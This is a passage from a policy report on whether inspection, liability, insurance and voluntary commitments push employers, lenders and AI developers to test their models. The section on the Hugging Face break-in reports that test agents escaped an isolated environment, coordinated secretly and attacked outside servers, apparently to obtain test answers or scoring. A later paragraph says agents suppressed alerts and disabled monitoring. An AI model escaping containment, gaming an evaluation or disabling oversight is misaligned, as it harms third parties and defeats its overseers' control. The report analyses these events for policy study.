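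Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers published were below 0.8, the level at which US employment regulators traditionally begin to suspect disparate impact. But in a companion study by Groves and colleagues, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level. Several auditors had clients that paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish the results.

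These interviews suggest that some employers tested and hid bad results. The city had made disclosure mandatory, but employers could treat it as voluntary. Job seekers could hardly pressure these employers to disclose by treating silence as a sign of bad results (the effect known as unraveling), because silence had too many innocent explanations.

### When auditors checked the city

New York's State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DCWP received only two complaints about automated hiring tools in that period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026).

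There may have been so few complaints because many never reached DCWP, or because employers were complying. When the auditors called the city's 311 hotline to report problems with hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

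DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies published the results. DCWP had not used its own written procedure for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

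The two counts show how much the result of a check depends on who carries it out. They do not measure how common violations were across the city, because all 32 companies had at least published an audit. The review did not cover employers that had published nothing, where one would expect the most serious violations.

In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), DCWP's commissioner at the time had told the city council that her agency had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to fill the gap. The agency was therefore unprepared to judge the audits it was supposed to enforce. Mayuga promised to continue an "education-first approach".

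DCWP may also have lacked the legal power to investigate proactively. Wright and colleagues state that the law gives it no such power, but the Comptroller's auditors concluded that it could look for violations without a complaint. If the auditors are right, DCWP chose to wait for complaints. If not, the city council would have to change the law before DCWP could inspect employers the way bank examiners inspect lenders.

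The penalties gave employers little reason to worry. They range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation lasting all year could cost at most $547,500. If the chance of being caught were one in a hundred, the expected cost would be at most about $5,500. The total could be higher because the law does not specify whether each tool, applicant or job advertisement counts as a separate violation. But an employer with a bad result might still prefer a small risk of a city fine to publishing evidence for a discrimination lawsuit.

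### What the city has changed

DCWP agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits every year, consult the technology office, and ask for demonstrations of hiring tools where appropriate. It declined to set up a way to find violations other than through complaints, to study why complaints were so rare, or to investigate all 17 potential violations fully. It cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread violations, though an agency that mostly waits for complaints would have difficulty finding such evidence.

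The agency has since gained a more assertive commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money. In *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026), he reported a budget of about $78.5 million and authorisation for 561 staff, a record for the agency, although it then had only 409. He listed many cases against delivery apps, restaurants and other businesses, but did not mention Local Law 144. By October he was emphasising enforcement of existing laws in the city's AI strategy, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The following month, in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools because it expected stricter enforcement.

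The city council has also enacted a law requiring a study of how algorithmic and automated hiring tools affect employees (*A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report*, 2026). In May 2026 Council Member Julie Won introduced a bill to create an AI oversight office within DCWP. The office would receive complaints, advise the public and recommend enforcement, but could not impose penalties itself. Making it easier to complain would help applicants who suspect that a tool has treated them unfairly, but would do less for the many who do not know that an employer used one.

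### Habit, memory and a written duty

Before 2025, examiners inspected lenders even though lenders had no general written duty to test. New York's employers did have a written duty, but they faced almost no inspection. Visible testing was far more common among the lenders that researchers studied than among the employers. This suggests that inspection does more than a written duty to make companies test, but other differences could also explain the gap. Lenders had decades to develop their methods and held their own data, whereas most employers rent hiring tools from vendors and had only just become subject to the law.

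Those decades also make it unlikely that lenders will stop testing abruptly. They have trained staff, software and established procedures, and repeating last year's test costs much less than designing a new one. They are probably more likely to drop expensive work, such as training thousands of alternative models or persuading the business side to accept a small loss of accuracy. A bank that no longer fears an examination could keep producing reports on disparities while gradually ceasing to act on them.

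US thrifts that lost their supervisors in 1983 had substantial extra holdings of risky assets by the end of 1985, little more than two years later, which gives a rough guide to how quickly behaviour can change. But lenders' testing may decline more slowly, because taking new risks earns money immediately, while dropping a test only saves its cost. Thrifts also had no reason to expect an examiner to return and ask why they had stopped testing.

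Any decline in testing will be easier to detect in mortgages than in car loans or credit cards, because mortgage lenders publish data on individual loans. But a widening gap in approvals could have other causes, such as a change in who applies. Researchers would learn more by repeatedly surveying the same lenders about how many alternative models they built and how often they adopted one.

Even without inspection, New York's law created business for auditors and led some employers to test their tools and at least one to stop using them in the city. But it let employers decide whether the law applied to them, and gave the public no way to check. Wright and colleagues recommend defining the covered tools by their purpose, so that an employer cannot escape the law by describing its decisions differently. They also recommend requiring all audits to go into one public repository. An official could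 then compare the list of employers using such tools with the list of audits, and find a missing test without waiting for a complaint. The city would still need someone to make that comparison and someone competent to read the audits.

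## Does the threat of lawsuits make developers test?

Federal examiners no longer ask lenders about disparate impact, but rejected applicants can still sue over it under some state laws and, for mortgages, the Fair Housing Act, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) points out. They can also sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to Black and colleagues, courts have consistently found that this act prohibits disparate impact.

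One lender's lawyer said the firm would not even review its models if it faced no fair lending risk, though the lawyer worried more about examiners than about lawsuits. No US agency routinely examines frontier AI developers, so most of the pressure on them to test has to come from the threat of lawsuits.

### How liability rewards care

Suppose a company spends *x* on care, and its chance of causing an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as it spends more. If an accident does harm *h*, the best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) shows that both main liability rules can lead the company to that level. Under strict liability, the company pays *h* after every accident, so it minimises the same sum. Under negligence, if the court sets the standard of care at the best level, the company meets it exactly, because with less care it would have to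 pay *h* after an accident, and more care would not reduce its liability any further.

Both strict liability and negligence give a developer a reason to find faults before its customers do. Under strict liability, a court only has to measure the harm and establish who caused it. Under negligence, it must also decide how much care was worth taking and how much the developer took. For a frontier model, that could mean deciding how many weeks a careful developer would have paid testers to try to misuse it. If developers expect courts to make mistakes, some may test more than is worthwhile, to be safe.

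Negligence also doesn't cover conduct that courts find hard to judge, and Shavell gives research and development as an example. Suppose a developer tests every model properly, but each release still has a 5% chance of doing $500 million of harm, which is an expected harm of $25 million. If it releases four such models a year, it imposes $100 million of expected harm but pays nothing under negligence, because it took due care each time. Strict liability would make it consider whether the fourth model was worth releasing.

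### When liability falls short

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four things that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether firms could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run. Liability has an advantage when firms understand their products better than officials do, which is usually true of AI developers. It also costs little until someone suffers harm.

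A firm's inability to pay weakens this incentive. In the earlier invented example, a product had a 10% chance of containing a fault that would do 500 million of harm. If a test costs 5 million and finds half of such faults, and each repair costs 20 million, testing and repair cost 6 million on average. Under strict liability, testing cuts the chance of a ruinous bill from 10% to 5%. A firm that can lose only what it owns will therefore test only if its assets exceed 120 million.

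Under a negligence rule, a firm that tests properly is not liable, so testing is worthwhile once its assets exceed 60 million. If courts accept the test as due care, negligence can therefore lead some smaller firms to test when strict liability would not. Neither rule would lead a firm with assets of 50 million to test. The largest AI companies could pay for an accident of this size, but not for a disaster costing trillions.

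Harm that is hard to trace causes a similar problem. Suppose fraudsters use a model, and their victims can identify its developer in only one case in ten. Even if the developer pays those victims in full, it covers only a tenth of the total harm, which is below the 14% that made testing worthwhile in the example with a perfect test. Shavell's 2008 article explains that courts could restore the incentive by awarding ten times the harm. They would first have to estimate the chance that a developer escapes liability, and in a misuse case the developer may argue that the criminal would have used another model.

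Sometimes victims do not sue even when they know whom to blame. If a model wrongly refuses someone a car loan, that person might pay an extra $2,000 in interest elsewhere, but hiring experts to examine the model would cost far more. Applicants can pool their claims, but someone must first notice that the model treated them unfairly. In Shavell's example, the injurer could prevent the harm entirely by spending a hundredth of what it would cost the victim. But a lawsuit would cost more than the harm, so nobody sues and the injurer takes no precaution. Lawsuits are also expensive for society. Shavell cites estimates that administering them costs a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

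Shavell concluded in 1984 that liability is appropriate for ordinary accidents, while major hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation. Frontier models resemble those hazards because their worst harms could exceed what any company could pay. Credit models cause smaller losses, but few victims are likely to sue. Regulators also make mistakes, because they often know less about the risk than the firms do. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, therefore finds that using both liability and regulation is generally better than relying on either alone.

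### Test results as evidence

In discovery, a plaintiff can demand documents such as test reports, lists of known failures and emails in which staff argue about a launch date. US law protects requests for legal advice and material prepared for litigation, but neither protection reliably covers tests run during ordinary development. A company can gain more protection by routing its testing through lawyers, but its engineers may then see less of what the tests found, much as some lenders hide disparity results from the people who build their models.

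One lawyer told Black and colleagues that testing without a legal mandate could add legal risk. *Regulators should support adoption of fair-lending algorithms*, an opinion article in National Mortgage News, gives a first-hand account of bankers and lawyers hesitating to use advanced searches for fairer models, because a successful search might imply that the old model broke the law. This gives them a reason to choose ordinary tests that support the model they already use.

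Suppose a lender's model approved 45% of 10,000 Black applicants last year, and a new search finds an equally accurate model that would have approved 50%. The lender now has evidence that it could have approved about 500 more of those applicants. A plaintiff would struggle to produce that evidence without the lender's data.

The article proposes that regulators treat a fairer model as US courts treat repairs after an accident. If a shop mends a broken step after a customer falls, the customer generally cannot use the repair to prove that the shop was negligent. But the federal rule of evidence behind this principle lets a plaintiff use the repair to show that a safer design was feasible if the defendant disputes it, and lenders often dispute whether a fairer model was feasible. Many courts also do not apply the rule to the investigation that led to the repair.

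An opinion article and one interview show that people fear testing could help a plaintiff, but they don't show how much testing this fear prevents. Many lenders in Black and colleagues' study searched for fairer models anyway and kept records to show their examiners. For them, the benefit of satisfying an examiner evidently outweighed the risk of helping a plaintiff, but developers without an examiner don't get that benefit.

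### A privilege that misses most model tests

US credit law tries to reduce this risk with a "self-test privilege", which prevents agencies and applicants from obtaining or using certain test results in cases under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* applies the privilege only if the lender runs the test voluntarily and designs it specifically to check compliance with ECOA or its regulation. The test must also produce information that the lender could not get from its loan files or other credit records.

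The last condition excludes most of the work involved in testing a credit model.

| What the lender does | Does the privilege cover the results? |
|---|---|
| Sends matched pairs of fictitious applicants to its branches | Yes, if it corrects any likely violation |
| Surveys mortgage applicants about their treatment | Yes, on the same condition |
| Calculates approval gaps from past applications | No, because the data come from existing files |
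| Trains alternative models on past loans | Probably not, for the same reason |
| Runs a test that a government agency requires | No, because the test is not voluntary |

If a protected test shows that a violation is more likely than not, the lender keeps the regulation's protection only if it takes steps to remedy the violation's cause and effects. A simple secrecy rule would protect the lender even if it did nothing. The lender may have to change a policy, for example, and offer credit to an applicant whom the test shows it wrongly rejected. These steps do not count as an admission.

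The privilege has other limits. A plaintiff can still learn that the lender ran a test, when it did so and what method it used. The lender loses the protection if it voluntarily discloses any part of the results or uses them in its defence, so it cannot publish a favourable finding and keep the rest secret. The privilege does not apply to suits brought only under state law. Once a court finds a violation or the lender admits one, the results can help determine the penalty.

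The privilege survived the CFPB's 2026 changes. Winthrop's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau removed only a phrase about prospective applicants from the section on the privilege. But another part of the rule may have narrowed the privilege indirectly. The privilege covers only tests of compliance with ECOA and its regulation, and the bureau now says that ECOA does not cover disparate impact. A lender that tests for disparate impact to comply with state law may therefore have no protection under this regulation, even if it uses fictitious applicants.

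### Can failing to test be negligent?

A developer that avoids testing may still be liable. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a US appeals court upheld a verdict against asbestos manufacturers that had failed to warn an insulation worker of the danger. The court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and said they must test their products, with research "commensurate with the dangers involved". Under that reasoning, a company cannot defend itself by saying that it didn't test and so didn't know of the danger.

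Courts that follow this approach turn ignorance from an advantage into a disadvantage, because a company with no test records must explain why it has none. The plaintiff must still prove that the failure to test contributed to the injury, which requires showing that a reasonable test would have found the fault. This is easier for a credit model, since an expert can calculate last year's approval gaps today. For a frontier model, the expert would have to show that testers would probably have tried the relevant prompts or tools before release.

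In a Florida case, a woman claims that ChatGPT encouraged a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A developer cannot test for one user's intentions, but it can test how a model responds when users describe violent plans. Its liability therefore depends largely on whether a court asks if it could have known about the particular crime or the general danger. Proposed federal legislation creating a duty of care would address some of this uncertainty.

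### What happened to medical implants

Evidence from other industries shows how companies respond to liability, though it rarely measures testing directly. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) studies US medical implants after a wave of lawsuits around 1990. Vitek, a small manufacturer of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a raw material and had far more money. Several large suppliers responded by refusing to sell materials for permanent implants.

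Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, before and after the lawsuits. Implant patents fell by roughly a third relative to the others, while the suppliers' own patenting of polymers did not change significantly. Congress limited suppliers' liability in 1998.

The comparison makes a general slump in medical technology an unlikely explanation. But patents measure new inventions, not how carefully firms test their products, so the study is better evidence of liability's effect on innovation than of its effect on safety. An earlier study by Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that low and moderate liability costs were associated with more product innovation across US industries, and very high costs with less, so the implant result may not hold at every level of legal risk.

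The suppliers' reaction is relevant to AI because frontier developers also sell to companies that build other products. A developer worried about lawsuits could test its model more thoroughly for medical use, or it could prohibit medical use in its contracts. Prohibiting it would be cheaper but would leave hospitals without a product that might have helped patients.

### Do insurers ask for tests?

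Insurers could turn the distant threat of a lawsuit into an immediate reason to test. Shavell explains that if an insurer can observe how much care a customer takes, it can set the premium to match the risk. In the earlier example, the average harm from an untested product was 50 million. With a perfect test, a developer could remove that risk for an average of 7 million and save nearly the whole premium. If the insurer can't observe the customer's care, it usually offers only partial cover, so that the customer still has some reason to be careful.

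Some specialist insurers do ask for tests. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, examines an AI model before insuring its performance. Armilla, a Canadian firm that began by evaluating AI systems, combines assessments with liability cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched in 2025, links insurance to an audit that includes attempts to make a customer's AI agents misbehave.

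These products mainly serve businesses that use AI for a defined task, where an insurer can measure how often the system makes mistakes. A frontier developer's worst risks are much harder to price. Some general insurers avoid AI risks instead. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. An exclusion removes the insurer's reason to ask about tests, but a solvent company must then pay for its own accidents, which may make it more careful.

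Insurance can also weaken liability. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite research on medical malpractice in which victims typically recovered no more than the policy limit and doctors rarely paid with their own money. If AI lawsuits follow that pattern, a developer with a modest policy may care little about harm above the policy limit.

### A settlement that ordered annual tests

The 2025 case against the student lender Earnest shows that a state can treat a failure to test as a violation in itself. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* alleges that Earnest never tested its lending models for disparate impact. Earnest's staff had chosen the factors and weights for one model, and the company then designed another partly or wholly to reproduce the resulting decisions.

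One input was the average loan default rate at an applicant's college. The state alleged that this input penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest's policy required its compliance officer to receive written confirmation that each new lending criterion met the company's fair lending rules, but the officer allegedly never received any.

The state argued that Earnest "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, a standard that leaves less room for a defence of ignorance. Earnest denied the allegations and settled without admitting a violation, so no judge decided whether Massachusetts law required the missing tests.

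On July 10, 2025, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan lender (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Besides paying the money, Earnest agreed to test its lending models every year and to list events, such as a model update, that would require additional tests. It must keep the results, correct any violations it finds and report to the state. After its first report, it must submit annual reports for three more years, and the state can request the underlying data.

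The agreement gives Massachusetts some of an examiner's powers over one lender, Earnest. This is stronger evidence of an effect on testing than a fine alone would be, because Earnest now has a specific duty and someone to check that it complies. But the settlement came almost eight years after Earnest stopped using the college default rate in September 2017. The state also had to investigate before it could impose these duties, and other lenders did not have to adopt them.

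The CFPB's rule removes only part of the lawsuit threat behind the agreement. Some of the state's claims relied on ECOA, but the state also alleged unfair conduct under Massachusetts consumer law. The federal rule does not change that law, although a lender could now argue that conduct the CFPB permits is not unfair.

### Claims that OpenAI shortened its tests

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, Matthew and Maria Raine ask a court to consider how long a frontier developer should test before release. They sued in San Francisco in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking over months of conversation. They also allege that OpenAI brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google and compressed months of planned safety testing into one week.

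OpenAI denied responsibility in its response that November and argued that Adam had misused the product. The family alleges that OpenAI shortened its testing. To win damages on that basis, they would need to show that a careful developer would have tested for longer and that the extra tests would probably have led to changes that prevented his death.

OpenAI changed its tests after the family sued. On the day they filed the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, in October 2025, that its standard safety tests for future models would also cover emotional reliance on ChatGPT and mental health emergencies other than suicide. These changes affect testing before release, so they are more relevant here than a new warning label would be.

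The timing suggests that the case may have contributed, but OpenAI faced other pressure in the same weeks, so the dates alone can't show how much the case mattered. The press covered the story extensively, and in September the Federal Trade Commission asked several companies, including OpenAI, how they tested chatbots that act as companions. OpenAI may also have acted to protect its users or its reputation once the lawsuit drew attention to the danger.

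In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three new lawsuits accusing OpenAI of negligence, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. More claims make it more likely that courts will define adequate testing. They also make OpenAI's internal test records more useful to the people suing it.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Testing can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating the hacking abilities of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. The models, which ran as agents that could use tools and carry out long tasks with little human direction, escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

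Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said that the agents accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

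Hugging Face believed that the agents broke out to get the answers to their cybersecurity test. METR thought they did so mainly to learn how OpenAI would score it. Either way, the evaluation gave the agents a reason to break out, and OpenAI's controls failed to stop them.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, removed safeguards during experiments and missed earlier signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

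Bonta relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which protects rights that a community shares. These laws let the state challenge how OpenAI develops its models without first proving that a released product was defective. The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. In terms of the testing inequality, the state wants OpenAI to bear more of the harm its work could cause.

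OpenAI told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. As of early December, the case was less than three weeks old, and the state's claims were still allegations.

The possible penalty is hard to estimate because it depends on how a court counts violations. The state wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000. If it found that OpenAI had misled a million people about its safety practices and counted each person as a separate violation, the total would be $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations. But a court order controlling future experiments could affect testing more than a small penalty would.

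### What changed after the attack

OpenAI announced changes to its testing in a report on August 26. It promised more isolated test environments, tighter restrictions on internet access and additional monitoring, according to Xinhua. Bonta's office announced its investigation in September, served a subpoena on September 30 and sued in November. The lawsuit therefore cannot have caused the August changes.

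OpenAI may still have acted because it expected a lawsuit. But the UK's AI Security Institute, whose managers did not face California's lawsuit, also tightened its controls after agents in one of its cyber tests acted against real people. The shock of losing control, or concern about the next accident, can evidently lead testers to make similar changes. The comparison is imperfect because a government institute has different duties and incentives from a company.

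The changes also concern the safety of the tests more than their thoroughness. Isolating a test securely protects outsiders while it runs, but the test may use the same tasks as before and find no additional faults. The lawsuit could therefore improve containment without changing what OpenAI checks before it releases a model.

The lawsuit has already made more information public. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that agents had escaped its control more than 80 times during tests. The company had told the public about only 27 of these incidents. If that is accurate, the investigation revealed many incidents that OpenAI had left out of its voluntary reports. Other developers now have a better idea of how often such tests can go wrong.

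The same lawsuit may make developers more reluctant to publish. Bonta cites OpenAI's own reports, including an October report that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, as Boone describes. A court could reasonably use those reports to decide whether OpenAI knew of the danger. But another company might decide to investigate less or describe its findings less candidly.

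The complaint's criticism of testing without safeguards creates a similar difficulty, because testers sometimes need to remove safeguards to learn what a model could do if a criminal bypassed them. A ruling that required strong isolation for such tests would push developers towards safer experiments, but one that treated removing safeguards as unreasonable in itself could discourage them from looking for the most dangerous abilities.

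### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU is changing several of the rules that make AI cases hard to win. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but need not prove that the manufacturer was negligent.

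Suppose a health app that uses AI gives someone dangerous advice that injures them. If the person presents enough evidence to make their claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include its test results. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must consider the company's trade secrets. If the company refuses to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

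The court also presumes a defect if the product violated mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If a case is so complex that the victim would have excessive difficulty proving the defect or its connection to the injury, even after disclosure, the court presumes that element once the victim shows it is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

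These rules make test records useful to both sides. A damaging report may help the victim, but a company that never tested cannot produce good evidence to rebut a presumption. The presumption for withholding evidence mainly discourages companies from hiding tests they have run. It does not fully solve the problem of companies staying ignorant by not testing, since a company cannot disclose a report that does not exist.

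A company can also defend itself by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. The standard is objective, so the company's own ignorance is not enough. If an established test would have revealed the defect, a company that chose not to run it should not be able to use this defence. For a frontier model, experts may disagree about whether a rare failure was undiscoverable or whether testers needed more time.

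EU countries may exclude this defence in some circumstances, so a developer could face different rules in different countries. Manufacturers also have a defence for defects that probably did not exist when they placed the product on the market. They cannot use it if the defect comes from a software update under their control or from their failure to supply an update needed for safety.

The directive leaves out many harms that testers look for. Individuals can claim compensation under it for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to certain property and the loss of data they do not use professionally. Discrimination and purely financial loss do not qualify on their own, so a person denied a loan because of a biased model would have to sue under another law. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a companion proposal that would have made fault easier to prove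 in other AI cases. A business such as Hugging Face could not claim under the directive, and the directive may not cover an experimental model that escapes during testing, because the model may never have been placed on the market.

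## Have AI companies kept their promises to test?

No court has yet settled how thoroughly a frontier developer must test before a release, but developers have promised governments that they will test. Four joint promises made since July 2023 deal directly with testing, and none sets a penalty for a company that breaks it.

| Promise | What companies said about testing | Deadline | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
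| White House commitments, July 2023 | Their own staff and outside experts will try to make new models fail or cause harm | None, since the promise applied at once | Nobody |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | They will assess risks before deployment, against limits they set themselves | A published safety framework by February 2025 | Nobody |
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, September 2026 | They will monitor models during training and use, and have an outsider audit the controls | An auditor hired by December 31, 2026 | The auditor and a committee of the company's own board |
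| Paris Call, November 2026 | They will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | None | Nobody yet |

### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the first set of voluntary commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed that September, and Apple became the 16th in July 2024. Elon Musk's xAI did not sign.

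The companies promised to red-team their models, which means attacking them on purpose to find out how they fail. They said they would do this internally and with independent experts "for all major public releases of new models within scope". They also promised to pay particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, models' use of tools and physical equipment, self-replication, and societal risks such as bias.

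In July 2023, "within scope" meant only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4. A company could therefore release a slightly weaker model without any duty to test it, even if that model was better at helping someone make a weapon. For the companies that signed in September, the White House instead set the threshold at each company's own best model.

The three-page document also left open how many testers a company should use, how long they should have, and what counted as enough testing.

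### Scoring the promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed all 16 companies that signed the commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the document's wording, then looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 decisions, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording.

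The average score was 53%, with a standard deviation of 19.5 points. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The average for red-teaming was 35%, and only Anthropic and OpenAI got full marks for it. Six companies had no public evidence of any red-teaming.

| Indicator | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reports what its model can do | 16 |
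| External red-teaming | 8 |
| Internal red-teaming | 7 |
| Reports its safety evaluations | 5 |
| Red-teaming that covers every listed risk | 2 |

Every company described its model's abilities, which also helps to sell it. Fewer than a third reported safety evaluations.

The overall average probably overstates how well the companies kept their promises. Half of them made no audio or image models, yet each of these received full credit, 13 points out of 100, for the promise to label AI-generated audio and images.

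The scores may understate how much testing companies did. With one exception, the commitments did not require companies to publish what they had done, so a company that tested thoroughly but published nothing would score zero. A shallow test described in a blog post could earn full marks. Some testing may indeed have gone unreported. Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI had public evidence of external red-teaming but none of internal red-teaming. It is more likely that they did not write about their internal tests than that they invited outsiders to attack their models without ever trying it themselves.

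*MIT Technology Review* learned somewhat more by questioning the seven original signers directly a year after they signed. Six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less on reporting and sharing information.

The scores also cannot show that the promises changed anything, because no one scored the companies before they signed. The first seven signers averaged 69%, while the group that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish their evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' ordinary practices were already closer to the commitments.

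The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger controls on AI, grades companies more broadly in its *AI Safety Index*. The July 2025 edition found that only three of seven companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantive tests for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale harm, such as helping with biological or cyber terrorism. The institute used different criteria and later evidence, but it too found that serious testing, or at least the reporting of it, was concentrated in a few companies.

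### Seoul and the companies' own frameworks

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific promise. They included xAI, Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu from China. Apple and Nvidia were not among the original signers. Each company promised to assess its models' risks before deployment, decide what level of risk would be intolerable, and publish a framework explaining how it would stay below that level. If no safeguard could keep a model's risk below that level, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

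Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published frameworks of this kind. Under these frameworks, a company names a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and tests each new model for it. If the model has the ability, or comes too close for the company to rule it out, the company must add specified safeguards before release. The White House commitments didn't specify in advance what a company must do in response to a test result. But the company still designs the test, interprets the result and can change the framework.

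The Seoul commitments set the Paris summit of February 2025 as the deadline for publishing frameworks. METR counted twelve companies that had published frameworks by the end of that year, some of which had joined the commitments later. xAI had only a draft ready for the summit and did not publish a final version until August.

Companies have since loosened some of their own terms. OpenAI's April 2025 revision lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce any adjustment publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. Before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it had committed to hold back a model if the required safeguards were not ready, whatever its competitors did. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole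 industry should do, and adds regular public reports on risk. Anthropic argued that the least careful developers would set the pace if careful ones paused alone.

The race model of Han and colleagues gives this argument some support, but in that model cheats were penalized and everyone could see who had cheated. OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, and it usually cannot see them. If several companies have such clauses, one careless release could give all of them a reason to relax their safeguards.

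### Rushed tests and late reports

Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski (2024), in the *Washington Post*'s *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test*, reported that OpenAI squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet the May 2024 launch date. Staff had sent invitations to the launch party before they knew the results. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The family in *Raine v. OpenAI* later based part of its case on that week of testing.

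OpenAI ran the tests, so it technically kept its promise. Wang and colleagues, whose evidence covers all of 2024, also gave it full marks for red-teaming. Under both the White House text and their scoring, a week of testing counts the same as three months.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro widely available in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually summarise their safety tests. It published a short card about three weeks later. Google said that the March version was experimental and that it had tested the model. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them. If Google's account is right, it tested the model on time but published the evidence late. During those three weeks, though, outsiders could not check whether Google had tested the model.

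A more recent report, Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, summarises a *New York Times* investigation, based on company emails, into the months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Staff had raised concerns about the security of OpenAI's models, and executives had called for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. OpenAI's general defence since the attack has been that other major labs face the same problem. If the newspaper's reading of the emails is right, pressure to finish tests quickly made the tests more dangerous.

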